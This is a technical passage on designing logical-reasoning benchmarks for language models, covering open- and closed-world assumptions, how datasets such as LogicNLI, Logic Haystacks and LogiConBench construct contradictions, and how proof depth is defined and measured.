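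A strong model may well notice this and be marked wrong for it. *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers* (2025) describes a system that translates problems into code for Z3, a general-purpose logic solver. The system's checks revealed incorrect answers in ProofWriter. Inferences that forward chaining misses are a likely source of these errors.

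The remedy is to run a full theorem prover on every item labelled neutral. The premises should be consistent with both the hypothesis and its negation, and the designer can discard any item that fails either check. The prover is also worth running on the other items, because an indirect argument may give a contradiction a shorter proof than the one forward chaining found.

### How models read missing information

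If a prompt doesn't specify a treatment of negation, the model has to assume one. Bao and colleagues gave six models 120 small rule bases and asked, without defining "not", whether a statement was definitely true, definitely false or impossible to determine. All four treatments of negation gave "true" for the 30 rule bases that had no loop. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both 2026 models, answered "true" on all 30. The older o4-mini answered "cannot be determined" on 18 of them, and three open-weight models did so on 11 to 22.

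None of the four treatments uses explicit negation, so the "cannot be determined" answers could come from mistakes or from an open-world reading, in which a negated condition needs its own proof. If a test did not state whether it assumed an open world, its errors would be equally hard to interpret.

*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) studies a simpler case that requires no chain of rules. Models see a list that does not contain a certain item and must decide whether this justifies a negative answer. The correct answer is "no" in half of the cases, where the list is complete for the question, and "unknown" in the other half, where the list is partial or covers something narrower. The table shows how often three fairly small models gave the wrong answer, without and then with an explanation of the rule.

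| Model | Wrong "no", rule unstated | Wrong "unknown", rule unstated | Wrong "no", rule stated | Wrong "unknown", rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 76.0% | 0.9% | 44.6% | 5.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.8% | 11.8% | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37.2% | 21.6% | 26.9% | 13.2% |

Without the rule, all three models tended to make the closed-world assumption, treating statements they could not prove as false. The prompt may have reduced this tendency, because the negative option was called "certified negative", which implies that a negative answer needs justification. Stating the rule reduced wrong negatives in every model, though Haiku then answered "unknown" too often.

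Models did much worse when a list's completeness was only hinted at than when it was stated explicitly. In some items the only clue was the name of the source, such as a "master index" for a complete list or a "highlights digest" for a partial one. Even with the rule in the prompt, the models correctly answered "unknown" for only 0–28% of these partial lists. A phrase such as "here are some facts" therefore cannot be relied on to establish an open world.

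Explicit instructions don't always work either. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) presents 320 scenarios, each under three stated assumptions about missing facts. In one scenario, a service has passed its unit tests, and a rule allows deployment if a service has passed its tests and has approval. The premises don't specify whether this service has approval, so "The service may deploy" is unknown in an open world and false in a closed one. In the third version, a "locally closed" world, a missing fact counts as false only if its property is on a list of complete properties.

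Overall accuracy ranged from 71% to 99.9% across six models. On the 192 scenarios where the assumption changes the answer, the share that a model got right in all three versions ranged from 18% to 99%. Overall accuracy hides these failures because the other scenarios have the same answer under every assumption. A program that always followed one fixed assumption would score 70% overall but get none of the 192 fully right.

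Models made the most errors with the locally closed version, typically by answering "unknown" about a property on the list. Of the two simpler assumptions, they followed the open-world one more reliably, with 87–100% accuracy compared with 69–99.7% for the closed-world one. Bao and colleagues found that stronger models can follow harder definitions too. Once the prompt named one of the four treatments of negation, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol made no errors on the main test set.

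### Wording the question

Two closed-world tests could give different answers for the same premises, because the closed-world assumption does not fully define "not". *PrologMCP* (2026) describes a tool for connecting language models to Prolog, and one of its prompts specifies this assumption but gives "not" two meanings. In a question, "Anne is not rough" is false if any chain of rules proves that Anne is rough. In a rule's condition, "not rough" holds unless the original facts state that she is rough, even if the rules prove it later. Under standard negation as failure, a proof by rules would also make the condition false.

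An open-world test needs less explanation. The following wording would cover it:

> Use only the facts and rules below. They are true but may be incomplete. A condition containing "not" needs support from the facts and rules, like any other condition. Answer "proved" if the statement follows from them, "disproved" if its negation follows, and "unknown" if neither follows. Failure to find a proof does not make a statement false.

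The answer options come from *LAMBADA* (2022), which uses them for ProofWriter's open-world questions. "Disproved" is better than "false" because it is harder to confuse with "not proved". Asking for the words is safer than asking for letters. In Bao and colleagues' tests, one open-weight model, DeepSeek-R1 32B, concluded that a statement was undefined in 80% of the relevant reasoning traces, but chose the matching letter in only 26%. In some of the remaining traces, the model reversed its conclusion, and in others it expressed the conclusion in words that the scoring program missed.

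A designer can check the labels and the model's answers by negating each hypothesis. "Proved" and "disproved" should then swap, while "unknown" should stay the same, as *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) explains. The paper also notes that models sometimes answer "unknown" because they are uncertain, even though the premises settle the question. Results should therefore count contradictions that a model called "unknown" separately from those it called "proved". If the "unknown" errors increase with depth, the model may be failing to complete the derivation or becoming more cautious.

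A short preliminary test can show whether the model follows the instructions. The designer asks about statements such as "Ana is tall" twice, first with open-world wording and then with closed-world wording. A model that gives the same answer both times is not applying the stated assumption, so its errors on the main test could come from that rather than from depth.

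## Constructing a contradiction that must be derived

Negating one of ProofWriter's derived facts always produces a single hypothesis that conflicts with consistent premises, both written in a narrow rule language. Four other datasets go further. LogicNLI lets the premises conflict with each other, and Logic Haystacks identifies which sentences are necessary for a contradiction. The Logic Chain Breaking Point puts a conflict in the middle of a chain of rules, and LogiConBench tests whether models can identify which combinations of statements can be true together.

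### LogicNLI's four labels

In *Diagnosing the First-Order Logical Reasoning Ability Through LogicNLI*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2021) set out to test a wider range of logic than RuleTaker does. Their rules can include "or", "if and only if" and "there is someone who". A program fills logical templates with random names and adjectives, works out what follows, and writes a first version in English. People then correct the grammar and any ambiguous wording. Each item in the main dataset has 24 facts and rules and one statement to judge under the open-world assumption.

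The label depends on whether the premises prove the statement and, separately, whether they prove its negation. In the table, *P* stands for the premises, *s* for the statement and ¬*s* for its negation, while ⊢ means "proves" and ⊬ means "does not prove".

| Label | Is there a proof of *s*? | Is there a proof of ¬*s*? |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | *P* ⊢ *s* | *P* ⊬ ¬*s* |
| Contradiction | *P* ⊬ *s* | *P* ⊢ ¬*s* |
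| Neutral | *P* ⊬ *s* | *P* ⊬ ¬*s* |
| Paradox | *P* ⊢ *s* | *P* ⊢ ¬*s* |

The first three labels are the usual ones. Tian and colleagues added "paradox" for statements that the premises both prove and disprove.

One of their examples, slightly reworded, has these premises:

- Fact 1: Harold is distinct.
- Fact 2: Daisy is not distinct.
- Fact 3: Alan is not distinct.
- Rule 1: If someone is alive, they are neither grieving nor worrisome.
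- Rule 2: If at least one person is distinct, then Alan is grieving.
- Rule 3: Harold is alive if and only if Alan is grieving.
- Rule 4: Someone is both worrisome and drab if and only if they are both colorful and distinct.

The statement to judge is "Harold is grieving". Its negation follows in three steps.

| Premises applied | New fact | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Fact 1 and rule 2 | Alan is grieving | 1 |
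| Rule 3 | Harold is alive | 2 |
| Rule 1 | Harold is neither grieving nor worrisome | 3 |

The label is therefore "contradiction", at depth 3. The proof needs fact 1 and rules 1 to 3, and deleting any of them would make the statement neutral. The only premise that mentions both Harold and grieving is rule 3, where Alan is the one grieving, so a model can't find the answer by looking for a sentence that denies the statement.

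The fourth label makes "contradiction" harder to establish. If the premises are known to be consistent, a model can stop as soon as it has proved that Harold is not grieving. In LogicNLI it must also check that nothing proves he is grieving, because a second proof would change the label to "paradox". Tian and colleagues added the label partly because a model that has to search for two opposing proofs has less room to guess. But the item's depth of 3 measures only the proof that Harold is not grieving, and leaves out the search for a proof that he is.

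In another example, Anna is static, and static or large people are clever. If anyone is clever, Bob is not good, and people who are not good are round. It follows at depth 3 that Bob is round. Adding the premise that Bob is not round makes both that statement and its negation provable, so "Bob is round" becomes a paradox. The proof that Bob is round has depth 3 and the proof that he is not has depth 0, and a designer who uses the paradox label has to control both depths.

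### Why one paradox does not make everything a paradox

Logicians use the name "explosion" for the classical principle that inconsistent premises prove every statement. The argument for it takes only a few lines:

1. Bob is round.
2. Therefore, Bob is round or Anna is a giraffe.
3. Bob is not round.
4. Therefore, Anna is a giraffe.

Line 2 follows because an "or" statement is true whenever one of its parts is. Line 4 follows because line 3 rules out the other part. The same argument works for any statement in place of "Anna is a giraffe", including "Anna is not a giraffe". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) credits the argument to William of Soissons, a twelfth-century logician.

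Under classical logic, then, the "paradox" label would depend only on the premises, so LogicNLI's four labels could never appear together for the same premises. If the premises about Anna and Bob were inconsistent, every statement would be a paradox, and if they were consistent, none would be.

LogicNLI avoids this by restricting inference. Tian and colleagues consider only reasoning "from cause to effect", which means applying rules from conditions to conclusions. They also assume that a statement and its negation are independent given the premises. In effect, "Bob is round" and "Bob is not round" are two separate facts, and having both leads to no new conclusions unless a rule uses one of them. "Anna is clever" therefore remains an entailment, and "Bob is clever" remains neutral.

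A logic without explosion is called paraconsistent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a school of logicians in fifteenth-century Cologne blocked explosion by rejecting the inference to line 4. LogicNLI's restriction has much the same effect. The program needs something like line 2, because Anna counts as "static or large" once she is static, but applying rules forwards never requires line 4. Paraconsistent logic is also useful in databases, where one mistaken entry shouldn't make the system answer "yes" to every query.

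A conflict can still spread through the rules. If the premises also included the rule "round people are kind", the program would derive "Bob is kind" from "Bob is round", even though the premises also include the negation of "Bob is round". "Bob is kind" would count as an entailment because the program couldn't prove that he isn't. It would become a paradox too only with a further rule, such as "people who are not round are not kind".

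Restricted inference is the weakness of this design because it gives some labels that a careful reader would reject. In the Harold example, Alan is grieving, and rule 1 means that nobody who is alive is grieving, so Alan is not alive. The rules do not prove this when applied only forwards, so "Alan is alive" is labeled neutral. "Bo is insured" was neutral in ProofWriter for the same reason. "Harold is colorful" has the same problem. Harold is distinct, so if he were colorful, rule 4 would make him worrisome, which the premises disprove.

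Human accuracy on a sample of 500 LogicNLI items was 77.5%. Some of the answers marked wrong may have been correct inferences of this kind that were missing from the answer key.

Items with one of the other three labels can also have inconsistent premises. With the premises about Bob, "Anna is clever" would still be labeled "entailment", even though those premises entail every statement in classical logic. Tian and colleagues made a simpler version, d-LogicNLI, by filtering out paradoxical propositions. Removing questions about Bob's shape does not necessarily remove the conflict from the premises, so anyone who wants strict contradictions should check the premises of both versions for consistency.

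### Logic Haystacks and the test for necessary premises

Logic Haystacks, by contrast, requires the premises to be consistent, however many there are. Sileo uses a grammar that generates each sentence in both English and first-order logic, a formal language that can express "everyone" and "someone". The grammar has 78 names and properties, three times as many as the earlier version. The larger vocabulary makes accidental conflicts less common, but names and properties still recur often enough for sentences to interact.

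Long random texts almost always contradict themselves somewhere, so the generator builds them up in stages:

1. It writes thousands of sets of 32 sentences.
2. It merges two sets and asks Vampire, a theorem prover, whether the result is consistent.
3. If the result is inconsistent, it takes the sentences that Vampire used to prove the conflict and deletes one at random. It repeats this until no conflict remains.
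4. It merges the resulting sets in the same way. The maximum size doubles each time, from 32 sentences to 4,096 after seven rounds.

Suppose one set contains "Everyone who is happy is rich" and "Mary is happy", and another contains "Mary is not rich". Each set is consistent, but the merged set isn't. The generator would delete one of the three sentences and check again. A sentence that conflicts with many others is more likely to be deleted, so the final texts probably contain fewer sweeping rules than the grammar produced.

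The generator then looks for a simple hypothesis that contradicts the merged set. This is easy, because more than 70% of the hypotheses Sileo tried produced a contradiction. Identifying which sentences cause the contradiction is harder, because a theorem prover returns one proof and there may be others that use different sentences.

Sileo's solution is a deletion test. The program removes the sentences of the proof one at a time from the full set of premises and uses the prover to check whether the remaining premises still contradict the hypothesis. If they do, the removed sentence was not necessary. The program keeps the item only if every sentence in the proof is necessary.

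Sileo illustrates the task with three premises and the hypothesis "Mary is not rich".

| Premise | Does the contradiction remain after deletion? |
|---|---|
| Everyone who is happy is rich | no |
| Mary is happy | no |
| Nina is rich | yes |

The correct answer is the first two premises. The program would not need to test the third, because the proof does not use it. If the premises also included "Mary is rich", Vampire might return a proof that used only this sentence, or one that used the rule about happy people. In either case, deleting a sentence of the returned proof would leave the other proof intact, so the program would discard the item.

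The test guarantees that the answer is unique. If deleting a sentence from the full premises removes the contradiction, every proof must use that sentence. When this is true of every sentence in one proof, any other proof must use all of them too. Deleting sentences from the proof alone would not guarantee uniqueness. In the example with the extra sentence, "Mary is happy" is necessary to the longer proof but not to the contradiction.

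The guarantee also holds when a designer shortens the text by removing distractors, as Sileo does to make versions with as few as 8 sentences. The necessary sentences are still there, so the contradiction remains. Deleting any of them still removes the contradiction, because every sentence in the shorter text was also in the longer one. The designer therefore doesn't need to repeat the test. The guarantee would not hold with negation as failure, because removing a fact could then create new conclusions.

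*Reasoning Core* (Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo, 2025) reuses the task to train language models and extends it to entailments. In one item, the hypothesis is that Paul is quiet. The first sentence of evidence is that Mary, Paul and Fred are the only people in the room, and the second is that everyone in the room is organised, is not quiet and can play the flute. Both sentences are needed to contradict the hypothesis, because only the first names Paul and only the second mentions being quiet.

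Uniqueness does not make an item deep, though. Sileo's test items have one, two or three necessary sentences, but that count measures proof length, not depth. One published example is a contradiction at depth 0, because the hypothesis is that Dorothy is an avid collector of autographed memorabilia and the necessary sentence is that she is not. The generator discards hypotheses that appear word for word in the premises, but this filter never removes a contradiction, because consistent premises entail any hypothesis that appears in them.

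Some items also depend on rules that the text does not state. For the hypothesis that David and Christopher hate each other, the only necessary sentence is that they like each other. The formal version must therefore treat liking and hating as incompatible. This assumption is reasonable, but it adds an inference that the count of necessary sentences leaves out.

The prompt also removes part of the task, because it states that the premises contradict the hypothesis and how many lines are responsible. A good score shows that a model can locate a contradiction when told there is one, but not that it would have noticed the contradiction unaided. The dataset includes entailment and neutral items, so a designer could ask for the label first and then for the evidence.

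### Denying a statement in the middle of a chain

The Logic Chain Breaking Point, the benchmark of Islam and colleagues, needs no grammar or theorem prover. A program draws random, meaningless words and links them with if-then rules. With X0 to X5 standing for those words, the contradiction items have this form:

- Rules: If X0 then X1. If X1 then X2. If X2 then X3. If X3 then X4. If X4 then X5.
- Irrelevant rule: If Y0 then Y1.
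- Fact: X0 holds.
- Denial: X2 is false.
- Question: Is X5 true?

The fact and the first two rules prove X2, which the denial contradicts. The number of irrelevant rules varies, and the denial comes either before or after all the other rules.

Islam and colleagues chose to deny X2 so that a model couldn't find the contradiction by comparing the denial with the question. If the premises denied X5 and the question asked about X5, the contradiction would be obvious from the wording. When the premises deny X2, the model has to derive a statement that the question never mentions.

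The design blocks that shortcut but leaves a simpler one. The denial is the only negative premise in the benchmark, and the correct answer to every item without it is "True". A program could therefore get every item right without following any of the rules, by answering "Indeterminate" if any premise is negative and "True" otherwise.

A designer could fix this by adding items with a harmless denial. In the example above, the premises could deny Y1 instead of X2. Nothing proves Y0 or Y1, so the denial causes no conflict, and X5 is still true. The two versions would contain the same kinds of sentence but have different answers.

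The item also contains two derivations of different depths. Four sentences produce the conflict: the fact, the first two rules and the denial. The other three rules matter only for reaching X5. Islam and colleagues always deny X2, so the conflict's depth is fixed at 2. Moving the denial to X1, X3 or X4 would change this depth without changing the text length, the number of rules or the question. The design is therefore a promising basis for a depth-controlled test, although the benchmark does not use it that way.

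### What "Indeterminate" can mean

The expected answer to the question about X5 is "Indeterminate", which Islam and colleagues describe as a label for abstention. The prompt never tells the model to use this word for conflicting premises (see the first section).

"Indeterminate" would normally mean that the premises neither prove nor disprove a statement, but these premises do both. A model could also answer "Indeterminate" without noticing any conflict. If it accepts the denial and treats X2 as false, the rule leading to X3 no longer applies. Nothing then proves X5, so "Indeterminate" is the natural answer. The benchmark would count this as detecting the contradiction.

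Some datasets adopt this kind of reading deliberately. *BoardgameQA* (Kazemi, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) presents rules that can conflict and states preferences between them. In its introductory example, Tweety is a penguin, penguins are birds, birds fly, and penguins do not fly. The last rule takes priority over the rule that birds fly, so the correct conclusion is that Tweety does not fly. The labels are "proved", "disproved" and "unknown", and every conflict has a resolution.

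The dataset contains two kinds of conflict. In the first, the rule that supports the answer has priority, so a model can ignore the opposing rule. In the second, the opposing rule has priority, so the model must check that the conditions of that rule are not met. In one item of the second kind, a rule has the frog build a power plant if it has more money than the lion and the dog combined, which it does. Under a higher-priority rule, anything that attacks the cat's green fields does not build one. Nothing proves that the frog attacks the fields, so the first rule applies.

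BoardgameQA's generator works backwards from the question. It picks a rule that would prove the answer, then picks rules or facts that would prove each of that rule's conditions, and repeats this until it reaches the chosen depth. It can add a conflicting rule at any step. This avoids RuleTaker's approach of generating rule bases at random and rejecting the shallow ones. However, preferences between rules settle every conflict, so the dataset tests whether a model can choose the winning rule, but not whether it can report that the premises are inconsistent.

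An example shows how much these conventions differ. Suppose the premises are that Ana is a courier, couriers are licensed, licensed people are insured, and Ana is not licensed. The question is whether Ana is insured.

| Convention | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Classical logic | both "true" and "false" have proofs | Inconsistent premises prove everything |
| LogicNLI | entailment | The rules prove that she is insured, and no rule proves that she isn't |
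| Logic Chain Breaking Point | indeterminate | The premises conflict |
| BoardgameQA | unknown | Stated facts override derived ones, so she is not licensed and the chain stops |

None of these answers is a mistake, so a test that accepts only one of them has to state the convention in its prompt. The safest option is to add a separate answer such as "the premises conflict", so that "unknown" can keep its usual meaning. Asking which sentences conflict would then show whether the model found the conflict or guessed.

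### LogiConBench and combinations of truth values

Each item in *LogiConBench* is a list of two to five statements, with no fixed premises or hypothesis. The task is to work out which combinations of true and false are possible for the statements. Three statements have eight combinations. In one version, the model judges whether a single combination is possible, and in a harder version it lists all the possible ones.

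The generator starts with a basic statement *p* and adds related statements: its negation, "*p* and *q*", and "*p* or *q*", where *q* is another basic statement chosen at random. It then expands each new statement in the same way. The result is a graph of statements linked by logical relations. For example, "*p* and *q*" implies *p*, and *p* is incompatible with its negation.

To make an item, the program samples two to five statements that are no more than six links apart, since statements further apart would barely constrain one another. It finds a short route through the graph that connects them all, then assigns "true" or "false" to each statement on the route and keeps only the assignments that respect every link. The combinations that remain are consistent, and the rest are inconsistent. Finally, the program rewrites some statements in equivalent forms and uses templates to translate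 them into English.

The review copy of the paper includes a worked example in symbols. The following sentences have the same structure:

1. The shop is open or the till is not locked.
2. The shop is open.
3. The lamp is on and the shop is not open.

The table compares the combinations that are really possible with the labels in the paper.

| Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Possible? | Label in the paper |
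|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | no | inconsistent |
| true | true | false | yes | consistent |
| true | false | true | yes | consistent |
| true | false | false | yes | inconsistent |
| false | true | true | no | inconsistent |
| false | true | false | no | consistent |
| false | false | true | yes | consistent |
| false | false | false | yes | consistent |

Two of the eight labels are wrong. In the fourth row, the shop could be closed, the till unlocked and the lamp off. In the sixth row, the shop is open, which makes sentence 1 true, not false. The paper's own rules for the links give the correct labels for both rows. The main text also prints two implication arrows backwards, as if "*p* or *q*" implied *p*, although the appendix prints them correctly. These errors may be in the paper rather than the program, but they show how easily a person can mislabel even three short statements.

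There is a deeper problem with checking one link at a time. Consider these statements, all of which the generator could produce:

1. The shop is open.
2. The shop is not open or the lamp is on.
3. The shop is open and the lamp is on.

Suppose the first two statements are true and the third is false. This is consistent with every link. The third statement implies the first, but a false statement can imply a true one. The first statement makes "The shop is not open" false, which places no restriction on the second. But the combination is impossible, because if the shop is open and the second statement is true, the lamp must be on, which makes the third statement true.

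The procedure as described would label this combination consistent. It misses the conflict because each link compares only two statements, and any two of these truth values are compatible. Every correctly drawn link expresses a real logical relation, so a combination that violates one is impossible. The "inconsistent" labels are therefore more reliable than the "consistent" ones. In the harder task, where a model must list every consistent combination, a correct answer to such an item would not match the answer key.

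This fault is easy to fix. An item involves at most nine basic statements, so its complete truth table has at most 512 rows, and a program can read from it exactly which combinations occur.

*LogiConBench* also doesn't record which statements cause a conflict. In the first row of the shop example, sentences 2 and 3 contradict each other without sentence 1. An item with five statements may therefore contain a contradiction between just two of them. A designer could apply Sileo's deletion test, treating each statement and its truth value as a premise, and keep only the combinations in which every statement is necessary for the contradiction.

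### Checking the labels

The four designs differ in where the conflict is and what the model must do with it.

| Dataset | Where the conflict is | What the model must give | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogicNLI | between premises and statement, or within the premises | one of four labels | Restricted inference misses some contradictions |
| Logic Haystacks | between premises and hypothesis | the necessary sentences | Many items may be shallow, and the prompt reveals that there is a conflict |
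| Logic Chain Breaking Point | within the premises | "Indeterminate" | The expected answer is ambiguous, and a negative premise gives it away |
| *LogiConBench* | among the truth values of two to five statements | a judgment on one combination, or a list of all consistent ones | Checking links separately can miss joint conflicts |

Only Logic Haystacks uses a theorem prover throughout its construction, but a prover could check the labels of all four. The two consistency checks recommended earlier for neutral items are enough to determine the classical label of any item with premises and a hypothesis.

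| Premises with the hypothesis | Premises with its negation | Label |
|---|---|---|
| consistent | inconsistent | entailment |
| inconsistent | consistent | contradiction |
| consistent | consistent | neutral |
| inconsistent | inconsistent | none, because the premises are inconsistent |

The last row is the classical counterpart of LogicNLI's "paradox", but it applies to every statement about those premises. For a contradiction, the deletion test adds one check for each sentence in the proof. "Ana is exempt" would therefore need six checks, two for the label and four for its necessary premises.

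The computation required depends on the language of the rules. In a rule base like RuleTaker's, a program can replace each variable with every name in turn, which leaves a finite problem that a solver can always settle. In full first-order logic, a prover may run indefinitely on a consistent set of sentences. If the prover reaches its time limit, the designer should discard the item rather than label it neutral. Generating Logic Haystacks took 12 days on 52 parallel threads, and Sileo reports that the method starts to become impractical beyond 4,096 sentences.

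A prover also checks only the formal version of an item, not whether the English has the same meaning. Mismatches are a particular risk in LogicNLI because people edited the sentences after the program had generated the logic. If an editor changed "someone who is not good is round" to "someone is not good and round", the original label would still pass the prover's check. A designer who allows such edits should have another person translate a sample of the finished sentences back into logic, without seeing the original formulas, and then run the prover on those translations.

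## How the depth of an item is defined and fixed

A theorem prover can settle an item's label, but not its depth. That depends on what counts as one step and on which proof the designer measures. The usual definition counts applications of the stated rules and takes the shallowest proof. Writing d(*f*) for the depth of a statement *f*:

- If *f* is a stated fact, d(*f*) = 0.
- Otherwise, each rule that concludes *f* gives a value of 1 plus the greatest depth among its conditions, and d(*f*) is the smallest of these values.
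- If *f* has no proof, it has no depth.

The definition uses the greatest depth among the conditions because a rule cannot apply until all of them are available. It uses the smallest value among the rules because one proof is enough. For the original premises about Ana, the calculation is:

```
d(courier)    = 0
d(licensed)   = 1 + d(courier)  = 1
d(insured)    = 1 + d(licensed) = 2
d(not exempt) = 1 + d(insured)  = 3
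```

Now suppose the designer adds the rule "Couriers are insured". Two rules then imply that Ana is insured, one giving a value of 2 and the other a value of 1, so d(insured) falls to 1 and d(not exempt) to 2. The hypothesis "Ana is exempt" becomes a contradiction at depth 2 instead of depth 3, even though all the original premises remain. The designer therefore has to recompute the depths after adding any rule, even one meant as padding.

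Zhao, Subotić and Scholz (2019) use the same definition in *Provenance for Large-scale Datalog* to help programmers find out why a Datalog program reached a wrong conclusion. They need the minimum depth because circular rules can give a statement infinitely many proofs. If Ana's premises included "Insured people are licensed", a proof could go from "licensed" to "insured" and back any number of times, but the depth of "Ana is licensed" would still be 1. Forward chaining finds this depth without repeating the loop forever. In some of the programs that Zhao and colleagues analysed, the shallowest proofs had more than 200 levels, compared with five in the deepest RuleTaker questions.

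A statement can have several proofs of the same minimal depth. For example, if a rule has one condition at depth 3 and another at depth 1, a proof could derive the second condition in three steps instead of one without becoming deeper overall. According to *Revisiting Semiring Provenance for Datalog* (2022), forward chaining that derives each fact only once corresponds to proofs in which every intermediate conclusion also has minimal depth. These proofs are better to publish with an item because they leave out such unnecessary steps.

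### Depth, length and width

Several other quantities tend to rise with depth and are easy to vary by accident. Proof length is the number of premises a proof uses. *QMFOL* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that sets depth and width separately, and defines width as the number of "and"s and "or"s in the rules. The table compares four versions of Ana's premises for the hypothesis "Ana is exempt", using the shallowest proof to measure proof length.

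| Change to the original premises | Depth | Proof length | Necessary premises | Width | Longest chain of rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Add "Couriers are insured" | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Change rule 2 to "Licensed and trained people are insured", and add "Ana is trained" | 3 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Add "People who are not exempt are taxed" and "Taxed people are listed" | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 5 |

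In the second version, only the fact and rule 3 are necessary, because there are two ways to get from "courier" to "insured" and deleting a rule from one leaves the other intact. In the last version, the chain continues beyond the contradiction, as it does in the benchmark by Islam and colleagues, where the chain has five steps but the denied statement is only two steps along it.

Proof length can grow much faster than depth. If every rule has two conditions and each condition needs its own derivation, a proof of depth 3 can use seven rules and eight facts, for a total of 15 sentences. A simple chain of the same depth has four. Each further level roughly doubles the length of the branching proof.

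Gaskell and colleagues trained a program to alter RuleTaker items so that a model would answer them wrongly, and used a solver to recompute the correct answers. The program fooled the model on 19.3% of items with a proof length of 1, 30.0% with a length of 2 and 47.4% with a length of 3 or more. Longer proofs in RuleTaker are usually deeper too, so these figures don't separate the effect of length from the effect of depth.

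One of the program's edits replaces a stated fact with a rule that lets the reader infer it from other stated facts. For example, if the text already states that Bo is tall, "Ana is trained" could become "If Bo is tall then Ana is trained". This adds an inference without changing the number of sentences. Gaskell and colleagues allowed up to three of these edits per item and expected the program to reach that limit, but it averaged 2.3. An extra inference evidently did not always make an item harder for the model.

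Proof length also depends on whether the designer counts a reused conclusion once or each time the proof uses it. In the earlier example, the proof that the lion is green uses "The lion is cold" once to show that the lion is nice and again as a condition of rule 3. The proof has three rule applications if the shared step counts once and four if it counts twice. Alrabbaa, Baader and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Good Proofs for Description Logic Entailments Using Recursive Quality Measures*, call the first count size and the second tree size, and treat depth as a third measure. They consider depth important because it reflects how much of a proof a person or program has to keep in memory while checking it.

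The choice of measure affects how hard it is to find the best proof. Once a program has listed the possible inference steps, it can find the smallest depth or tree size efficiently. Finding the smallest size is harder because a longer proof of one condition may be the better choice if it reuses steps that another condition needs anyway. This problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. If no steps are shared, a program can choose the best proof of each condition separately, and *Finding Small Proofs for Description Logic Entailments* (2020) does this with a method similar to Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm.

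A program can list every proof for rule bases as small as RuleTaker's. For a text with thousands of sentences, the designer can still determine the depth exactly but may have to settle for an upper bound on the proof length.

### Conflicts with a derivation on each side

The definition so far gives the depth of one statement. That is enough when the premises contradict a hypothesis, because the hypothesis needs no derivation. When the premises contradict each other, both conflicting statements may need to be derived. Suppose Ana's premises also include "Ana is a volunteer" and "Volunteers are exempt". Then "Ana is not exempt" follows at depth 3, and "Ana is exempt" follows at depth 1.

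A designer could summarise this conflict by the larger depth, 3, or by the sum, 4. The two summaries can rank conflicts differently.

| Depths of the two sides | Maximum | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 and 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 and 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 and 3 | 3 | 6 |

The maximum of the two statements' depths is the round of forward chaining in which both are first available. This measure suits a program that applies every available rule at once. The sum of the depths is closer to the number of steps a model takes when it writes out one derivation and then the other.

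A disadvantage of the maximum is that it depends on where the reader notices the conflict. With the original premises and the hypothesis "Ana is exempt", the two sides have depths of 3 and 0. Rule 3 states that insured people are not exempt, so a reader can also infer that exempt people are not insured. This gives "Ana is not insured" after one step, which conflicts with "Ana is insured" at depth 2. The maximum falls from 3 to 2, but the sum is still 3.

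The sum counts shared steps twice. If both sides of a conflict have depth 3 and both start by deriving "Ana is licensed", the sum is 6 but there are only five different steps.

It is therefore best to publish both depths, so that other researchers can calculate either the maximum or the sum. In the simplest design, one side is always a stated fact, so the maximum and the sum are equal. If both sides must be derived, the designer can fix the depth of one and vary the other. If a conflict produces further conflicts through later rules, the depths should be those of the shallowest conflict.

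### The proof system determines the number of steps

Counting the steps in a theorem prover's proof often does not give an item's depth, because many provers, including Vampire, use resolution, a method whose steps do not match applications of the stated rules.

Resolution first rewrites each rule as an "or" statement. For Ana, "Couriers are licensed" becomes "Ana is not a courier, or Ana is licensed". Each step then takes two statements, one containing a claim and the other its negation, removes the claim and its negation, and combines what is left into one statement. If nothing is left, the original statements cannot all be true, and the series of steps is called a refutation.

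Ana's four premises and the hypothesis "Ana is exempt" make five statements. Each resolution step turns two statements into one, so a refutation that uses each statement once has four steps, whereas forward chaining applied only three rules. The extra step is the final contradiction between "exempt" and "not exempt". The counts differ more when rules have several conditions. Forward chaining applies a rule with three conditions in one step, but basic resolution needs three steps to cancel them.

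Resolution can also combine rules before using any facts. For example, it can merge rules 1 and 2 into "Couriers are insured". A chain of 128 rules, together with the fact and the denied conclusion, has 130 statements, so the refutation has 129 steps. These steps can fit into eight levels if resolution merges neighbouring statements in pairs, then merges the results in pairs, and so on. The contradiction then has a depth of 8, compared with 128 when the rules are applied one at a time, starting from the fact.

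Even systems that resemble everyday argument can disagree. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicGraph*, build proofs from seven basic forms of argument, and show that other forms can be made by combining them. Consider this argument:

- If the shop is open, the lamp is on.
- If the café is open, the sign is on.
- The lamp is off or the sign is off.
- Therefore, the shop is closed or the café is closed.

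Logicians call this a destructive dilemma. It takes three steps in Wu and colleagues' system, but would take one if they had included it as an eighth form. Alrabbaa and colleagues mention an extreme case, in which an explanation goes directly from a minimal set of premises to the conclusion. Measured that way, every contradiction that needs an inference would have a depth of 1.

Depth 5 in one dataset may therefore not be comparable to depth 5 in another. A designer should specify the permitted inference steps and calculate depth from them, even if a prover that works differently has checked the labels.

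### Items with several proofs

It is not unusual for a question to have more than one proof, and in rare cases a ProofWriter question has more than 3,000. Saha, Yadav and Bansal (2021), in *multiPRover*, found that up to 13% of the questions in a RuleTaker dataset had several proofs, and that multiple proofs were more common at greater depths. A question's proofs often overlap: among questions with four proofs, about 75% had at least one sentence and one connection between sentences that appeared in all four.

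Extra proofs are a problem for a depth test because they give a model more ways to succeed. If deep items have more proofs than shallow ones, accuracy may fall less with depth than it would otherwise. The recorded depth is also that of the shallowest proof, and the model may have followed a different one.

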